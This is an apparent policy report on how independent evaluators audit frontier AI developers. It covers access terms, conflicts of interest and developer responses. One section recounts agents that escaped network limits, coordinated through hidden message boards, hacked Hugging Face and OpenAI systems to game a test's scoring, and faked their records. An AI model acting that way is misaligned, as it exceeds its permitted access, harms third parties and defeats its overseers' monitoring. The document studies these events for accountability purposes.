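| Systems | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | What OpenAI declines to add on request |
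| Staff | Encouraged to share information as with a colleague | Those OpenAI has approved; others only with OpenAI's knowledge | Those OpenAI has approved |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto over findings | Staff conversations need OpenAI's attestation or separate proof | Nothing about internal-only models |
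| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other two arrangements are vaguer. METR will run two assessments at OpenAI, one on alignment and one on monitoring. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, noticed that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. According to ITPro, OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. That sounds closer to a technical collaboration than to a check on the company.

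Under Apollo's rule on conversations, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this on the strength of the conversation alone. It must either get a formal attestation from OpenAI or establish the fact some other way, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings. But asking for an attestation can reveal to OpenAI what its staff have been saying, and an engineer who foresees that may keep quiet.

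Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but is not allowed to publish results about it, so its public report will cover only released models. This is a serious gap, because evaluators are placed inside a company largely to examine models the public can't reach, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Besides OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee, which is a protection if its members are willing to overrule OpenAI's executives.

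Transluce has also agreed with OpenAI to seek broader and deeper access in early 2027. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. In its report, it will record the conditions using a standard form created by the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets minimum conditions for such work.

### What Sam Altman promised

Altman said in September that outside evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Two months later, Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

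OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond the approved list, and can use an established process to get a statement from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which doesn't specify how outside assessments should work.

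The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had none either and had announced terms much nearer to Altman's phrase a month earlier. thezvi seems right to argue in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that people should be glad credible evaluators are doing valuable work that nobody forced on OpenAI, and should also say plainly that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. The planned follow-up in 2027 will show whether the November terms were a first step or a retreat.

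Still, comparing METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI makes Anthropic's programme look better than it is. An evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier can't publish at all without the company's approval, a stricter rule than either Apollo or Transluce accepted. Anthropic's programme is better than OpenAI's for the one evaluator Anthropic trusts most, but a newcomer may well be better off with OpenAI's terms.

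### Who controls the report?

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, one of the people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic published its terms with METR a week later.

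The companies feared that an outside evaluator's staff would carry trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. These fears are reasonable, since METR, for instance, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a bar on working at two developers would further limit the small pool of people who can do this work, and staff will tell an evaluator less when a colleague is watching.

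Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it said it kept the right to comment on and approve reports until the firms had learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

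The answers leave open how the companies interpret "confidential". Reuters saw a type of contract already in use that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a company defines confidentiality broadly, that clause gives it nearly a veto over publication. A model's training method, for example, may be both a valuable secret and the reason the model learned to deceive. Anthropic's approach of fixing narrow categories in advance is better because it settles the definition before anyone knows which findings will be embarrassing.

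METR's own work in 2026 shows how much these rights can vary for a single evaluator:

- For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve the public summary.
- For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in public but had no editorial control, as METR explains.
- For its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) published a plainly negative verdict, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

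In that last review METR objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that research would speed up substantially before it was fully automated. This is good evidence that METR will contradict a company it works with closely, at least about the quality of an argument. It would be harder for METR to report that Anthropic had hidden an incident, and no such finding is on record so far.

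In September evaluators published a letter with their own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's admission about the Hugging Face report suggests that she is right.

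### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need AI companies' employees to be willing to talk to them. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected three safety researchers of leaking details of its internal model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with that person. A week later, the company called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* traces the investigation to a September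 article about OpenAI's Astra model, whose design reportedly improves performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to people.

OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. It has alleged a pattern of misconduct but given no details publicly. The researchers deny the leak and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They also say they had been pressing the company to share more on safety with the rest of the industry. Balesni says OpenAI fired them for speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

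Outsiders can't tell which account is true. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its designs, and disappearing messages look bad during a leak inquiry, though many people use them for privacy. Either way, other OpenAI employees now know that informal contact with an outside researcher can get them fired, but they don't know where the company draws the line. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The November rules won't reassure them, because staff who are not on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo until OpenAI has been brought in.

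The dispute also concerned model architecture, the one subject that even METR's team at Anthropic can't study freely. Architecture is a legitimate trade secret, but it also helps determine whether people can follow a model's reasoning, and therefore whether monitors that read this reasoning will work. An evaluator who isn't allowed to examine the architecture has to take the developer's word on whether a new design has weakened the monitors, or test them from outside and possibly miss the change.

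Anthropic's June framework would prohibit retaliation against anyone who reports a concern in good faith to the government "or other appropriate recipients". Lawmakers could explicitly include qualified evaluators among those recipients. Employees would then know that good-faith reports to evaluators were protected, whatever their employer's policy on outside contacts.

### A small world

Few people know enough about frontier models to evaluate them, and many of them have worked for a developer, live with someone who does, or hope to be hired by one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Around the same time, an Anthropic employee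 left to work at METR.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges argues that by that standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from Anthropic. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

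The point about authority is the strongest of the three. Social ties can bias a person in either direction, and METR has published a harsh review of Anthropic's work. Even an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic would have the same problem if the company could end the arrangement at will.

Other critics object to METR's roots in the part of the AI safety community that is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose members have given a lot of attention and money to the risk of an AI catastrophe. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, is among those who say METR isn't really independent of Anthropic, whose founders have ties to the same movement. The funding overlaps as well. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which in 2022 received about $1.5 million on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy. Holden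 Karnofsky, who then co-led that foundation, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei.

METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, though it gets free access to their models. Developers and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to evaluate its models. That is true, but it doesn't resolve the concern about independence, because the jobs that gave evaluators their expertise also gave them ties to developers.

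The criticism about effective altruism concerns a shared outlook. Evaluators who agree with Anthropic that loss of control is a leading danger will look for it carefully, but may take less interest in issues such as discrimination or the concentration of market power. They are also unlikely to be lenient with a model they fear. A developer that wanted leniency would do better to hire evaluators who think the whole subject is exaggerated. The best protection against a shared outlook is to use several evaluators with different outlooks, which supports Anthropic's plan to add a consultancy and OpenAI's choice of four assessors.

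Accenture has a conflict of interest because Anthropic, the company it evaluates, pays it. Accenture will evaluate and attack Claude models through Faculty, an AI business it bought this year. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent, but it pays Accenture directly for the first phase. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so if a critical report frightened customers away from AI, the firm could lose more than it earns in evaluation fees. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers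 the computing and the workspace.

### Remedies

Accountants, safety inspectors and credit-rating agencies have struggled with versions of this problem, so most of the proposed remedies are familiar. Anthropic's June framework lists most of them. A licensing system could require evaluators to certify their independence and disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. A common industry fund or the government could pay evaluators, so that no single developer was their customer. Cooling-off periods would stop people from moving directly between an evaluator and a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company's November rules also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

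The framework also warns against "evaluator shopping", in which a developer seeks out the least demanding evaluator. Suppose five licensed evaluators are all honest, and each independently has a 30% chance of judging a borderline model acceptable. If the developer must accept one evaluator at random, the model passes 30% of the time. If the developer can quietly consult all five and publish only the best verdict, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

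To counter shopping for favourable evaluators, Anthropic suggests that a government agency rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A simpler rule would require developers to disclose every evaluator they had engaged, including those whose reports they never used. That wouldn't prevent shopping, but readers could at least see which other evaluators had examined the model.

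If a cooling-off period barred people who left a developer from evaluating any frontier model for two years, evaluators would lose many of the applicants who understand the systems best. Barring them only from evaluating their former employer would keep most of the benefit. Moves from evaluator to developer may be more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to please developers before leaving.

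### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Certain polluting plants there had to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan conducted with the regulator.

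The experiment covered 473 plants, of which 233 were chosen by lottery for a reformed system while the rest kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of negotiating a price with the plant.
- Technical staff who did not work for the auditor returned to measure a random fifth of the readings again.
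- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulate matter, the dust and soot from their chimneys. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

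Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The auditors' honesty depended on who chose and paid them. Licensing and ethics training alone would probably have achieved much less.

The reform introduced random assignment, a central fund and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. A government that copied only the cheapest part couldn't tell from the experiment how well that part would work alone.

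Some of the remedies from pollution auditing are also harder to apply to AI evaluation. Gujarat's regulator had a numerical limit, and anyone with the right instrument could measure a chimney again. No such limit exists for a model's tendency to deceive, and two honest evaluators may read the same transcripts and disagree. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second opinion, they would learn to give the conventional answer. Repeat checks would work better for factual questions, such as whether a test gives the same score when someone else runs it, or whether the report describes the logs accurately.

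Even a modest number of such checks would deter dishonesty. If a second evaluator rechecked a random fifth of the factual claims in a report, someone who had slanted one claim would have an 80% chance of going undetected. Someone who had slanted ten would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰).

Random assignment is difficult in frontier AI because evaluators are scarce. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough similarly skilled auditors to assign them at random, while frontier AI has only a few developers, and a specialist in pathogens can't replace a specialist in the inner workings of models. A developer would also have to give outsiders access to its most valuable secrets, and would insist on some right to reject them on security grounds. Choosing at random from a short list of screened evaluators would be a workable compromise, provided that a government agency drew up the list.

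Auditors in Gujarat had a financial reason to please the plants, and the reform removed it. The largest difference for METR and Transluce is that they already take no payment from the companies but depend on them for access. A pooled fund would therefore solve most of the problem with Accenture but hardly any of the problem with METR. A right of entry would help METR more, because a developer could not then end an evaluation because it disliked the last report. Plants in Gujarat had to accept an audit every year, and that obligation contributed to the experiment's results.

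Anthropic's June framework would partly address this problem by letting an agency act against a developer if the evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or lacked the time and access for a proper evaluation. A developer that dismissed a critical evaluator would then have to explain itself to the government as well as the press.

### Independent of what?

An evaluator can pass all of these tests and still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but appears too narrow to change what employers do.

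In both embedded programmes, the company has a large say in what is evaluated. OpenAI agreed a separate question with each of its four assessors, and Anthropic chose the chapter that SecureBio is reviewing. The topics are important and somebody has to divide up the work, but even a company that sincerely wants outside criticism will tend to ask about the dangers it already knows. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic helps here, because people who can read most internal systems may find a problem that nobody thought to ask them about. Where the scope is fixed beforehand, an evaluator can at least publish a list of what it asked to see and was refused, as Transluce has promised to do.

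## Have outside evaluations changed what developers do?

An evaluator's right to publish matters little if nobody acts on the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, counted how often AI companies had publicly acted on such findings.

Researchers gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. Many findings needed no response from developers, so they kept 211 that were adverse, rested on test results, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

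A response counted only if the company made a specific and proportionate change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the change publicly and credit the outside finding. The study found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model will help plan a cyberattack, and the developer retrains it. If the system card credits the report, the finding counts among the 25 successes. If the developer says nothing about the change, or announces "improved safeguards" without naming the report, the finding counts among the other 154. The 86% therefore includes any findings that developers acted on without crediting the report. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Developers also had only about three months to respond to the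 latest reports before the study appeared. The study concludes only that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

Governments did not do much better. The study documents some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is much better documented than most of these findings because OpenAI and its outside investigators both published long reports on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the incident to an impossible training task. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's network. It failed,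 but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload a file it needed. More agents found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May some were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and noticed the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator control of it, blocked the routes they had used, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

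The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks built a new message board by writing messages in folder names. Two days later, one of them found and shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents then attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

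Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and announced this the next day.

### What six days on site could show

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack.

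Their main finding was that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program, and not to steal the answers, as a common account has it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked commands, all on a small scale.

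OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scoring. Without the outsiders, the public would have had a less accurate idea of the agents' motive.

The investigators could answer only the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. These did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's fixes would work, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the model that led the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and could not rule out that some agents had deleted evidence of what they did. The investigators used AI agents for much of their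 analysis, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI had set the scope to run from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote in a letter to Altman that by early September outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by the agents on the German website. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six groups of investigators found the other undisclosed sites. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, and compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage. That is harsh on the report,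 which is detailed about the week it covers and open about its gaps. But the terms did keep the investigators from asking how many other incidents there had been, which turned out to be an important question.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

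These changes are expensive, but they resulted more from the incident than from the investigators' work. OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood nine days after learning that its agents were responsible, and the investigators' remit did not include its plans for fixing the problem. OpenAI says that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The investigators also showed the company earlier versions of their report, which may have influenced it further, but neither side has listed any fix that came from the investigators.

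Before the incident, OpenAI was already using the most useful safeguard, monitoring models' reasoning, in many frontier training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, which came out in May and covered OpenAI, had also given a general warning in a section on agents that broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. That warning evidently did not lead OpenAI to extend its monitors to a test full of impossible tasks.

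### Fixes that followed a test

Outside testing has most clearly led developers to fix specific security flaws. In 2025 CAISI combined the flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of being told.

The same product also changed before launch. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Red teams also exposed seven universal exploits, and UK AISI had access to the agent's internal reasoning. Engineers used the findings to write fixes.

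In both cases, the company had agreed to the testing, the testers could show a working attack, and the company could fix the problem without giving up the product. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the ideal as a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the decision to release. The retest is easy to skip, and METR and Redwood, for example, did not verify OpenAI's patches to its monitoring system.

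Concerns that would be more burdensome for a developer to address seem to have had less effect, though the examples are less clear. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable". According to Blumenthal's letter, safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face investigation, warned that Astra's design could make such investigations harder in future. OpenAI had paused some work on Astra to strengthen its security, but released the model with this weakness.

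In June, a senior government official made a similar complaint about Anthropic, telling Fox Business that the company had not taken a request to fix issues with Claude Fable 5 seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restrictions 18 days later, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The official was defending the order, so this account is not neutral evidence that Anthropic had ignored a serious problem.

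### Why the public record is weak evidence

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators got round each one's safeguards within 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four companies responded by describing their work to strengthen safeguards. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on Astra, which generally refused more often.

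It is hard to know whether the GAO's test caused any of this. Developers often update their safeguards, and OpenAI would have replaced the older model with Astra anyway. OpenAI also ran the comparison itself. The GAO did not reveal which chatbot had produced which results, partly to stop others from repeating the attacks. That was sensible, but it means nobody can match a finding to a particular company's fix. The Belfer count could not include findings like these because it requires an identifiable model or developer.

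Developers also influence what becomes public. Charnock and colleagues describe an arrangement that lets a developer keep adverse findings out of the public report, leaving only a statement that a review took place. This makes developers more willing to take part. Even METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which the companies could not veto, left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

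Companies have more reason to publicise a flaw they fixed in a day than one they decided not to fix, so the success stories probably overstate how often developers fix the flaws evaluators find. But evaluators also report some flaws privately before a release, and if the developer fixes them and nobody publishes the report, those fixes will be missing from the Belfer paper's count. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

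### What record would settle it?

Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports that explain the evaluator's methods, evidence and unresolved questions. If the recommendations and the developer's responses were also public, readers could judge whether the proposed fixes are adequate. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, whose authors include the computer scientists Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan, proposes that evaluators submit flaw reports and that developers set up programmes to receive them, as in software security. In his letter, Blumenthal asks for a list of the recommendations from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that the company rejected or did not carry out, which is information companies rarely volunteer.

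A public register could combine these ideas. Each entry would record when the developer received the finding, what it did or why it declined to act, and what the evaluator found when it retested. The developer would also have to deposit its existing plans with a third party before seeing the finding, so that it could not later misrepresent whether the finding had prompted a change.

Evaluators could measure the effect of their reports by experimenting with minor flaws, where a short delay would do little harm. Suppose they find 100, report 50 chosen at random immediately, hold back the rest for a month, and then test all 100 again. If the developer has fixed 30 of the reported flaws and 12 of the others, it would probably have fixed about 12 of the reported ones without being told, so the reports led to about 18 of the 30 fixes. Evaluators would not need the developer to explain its motives.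 They would learn little from the experiment about dangerous flaws, which they must report at once and which are usually harder to fix.

### Does testing work without other tools?

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, told Rubio-Licht (2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen listed measurement standards, channels for telling relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear allocation of responsibilities. Without these, Bogen warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) had already argued that developers' evaluations needed to be combined with codes of practice, incident reporting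 and monitoring after release.

Taken literally, Bogen's claim is too strong, because OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within a day though no law made it do so. But a company wants to fix a flaw that lets strangers take over its customers' computers. Testing alone is likely to achieve much less when a fix would delay a release or make a model less capable. The evidence from Gujarat supports this, since the factories that cut their pollution most were those with the most to fear from the regulator.

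The Hugging Face case supports Bogen's point about responsibilities especially well. In June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using a message board and probing the network, but the test went on. OpenAI's response included clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. An outside evaluator who had found the message board first might have reported it to the same on-call staff and received the same answer.

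A duty to fix deficiencies is the most powerful of Bogen's tools and the hardest to design. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) asks whether a Democratic House of Representatives will pair audits with mandatory fixes. If the duty were badly written, a developer could satisfy it by training its model to pass the one test it had failed, so evaluators would need to test again with new tasks. The duty could also discourage companies from volunteering for evaluation, since a bad finding could force them to rebuild their models. Wijk and colleagues already worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders when the worst consequence was an embarrassing report. Lawmakers who require fixes would therefore have to require access as well.

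## What do current laws and agreements require?

As of December 2026, no American statute requires developers to let outsiders test a frontier model or to fix the problems they find. The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add a mandatory outside audit in 2028. The European Union has broader requirements and far larger fines. China tests chatbots before public release, but mostly for forbidden content.

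### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

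The accord fits on one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its description of "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
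- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and oversees the fixes.

An incident at OpenAI in June shows why a company might want all four. A monitoring tool worked and flagged agents scanning the network, but staff let the test continue. An internal team with enough authority might have stopped it. An outside auditor who traced a few old alerts could have noticed that they led to no action, and told the board.

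The outside reviewer's job under the accord is fairly narrow. An auditor could confirm that every monitor runs as designed without measuring whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to cover both an accounting firm and METR. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government did not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

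The accord is not legally binding. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official compares it with the agreements that the US government negotiates with companies over foreign investment, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and the word "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

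On 3 December the White House published dates for the commitments, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent directors check its compliance by then |

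The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies will also hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, and will write those standards themselves. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

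The accord may gain some legal weight indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. Someone suing a developer for negligence could ask why it had no outside auditor when its rivals did. A company that announces a safeguard it doesn't have could also face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies and is expected to compel executives to testify.

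The signatories also conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps". A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report could be the first sign of whether the administration wants to go further.

### Three states with nearly the same law

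California's governor signed SB 53, the first American law on frontier developers, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December and amended it in March 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely resemble those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

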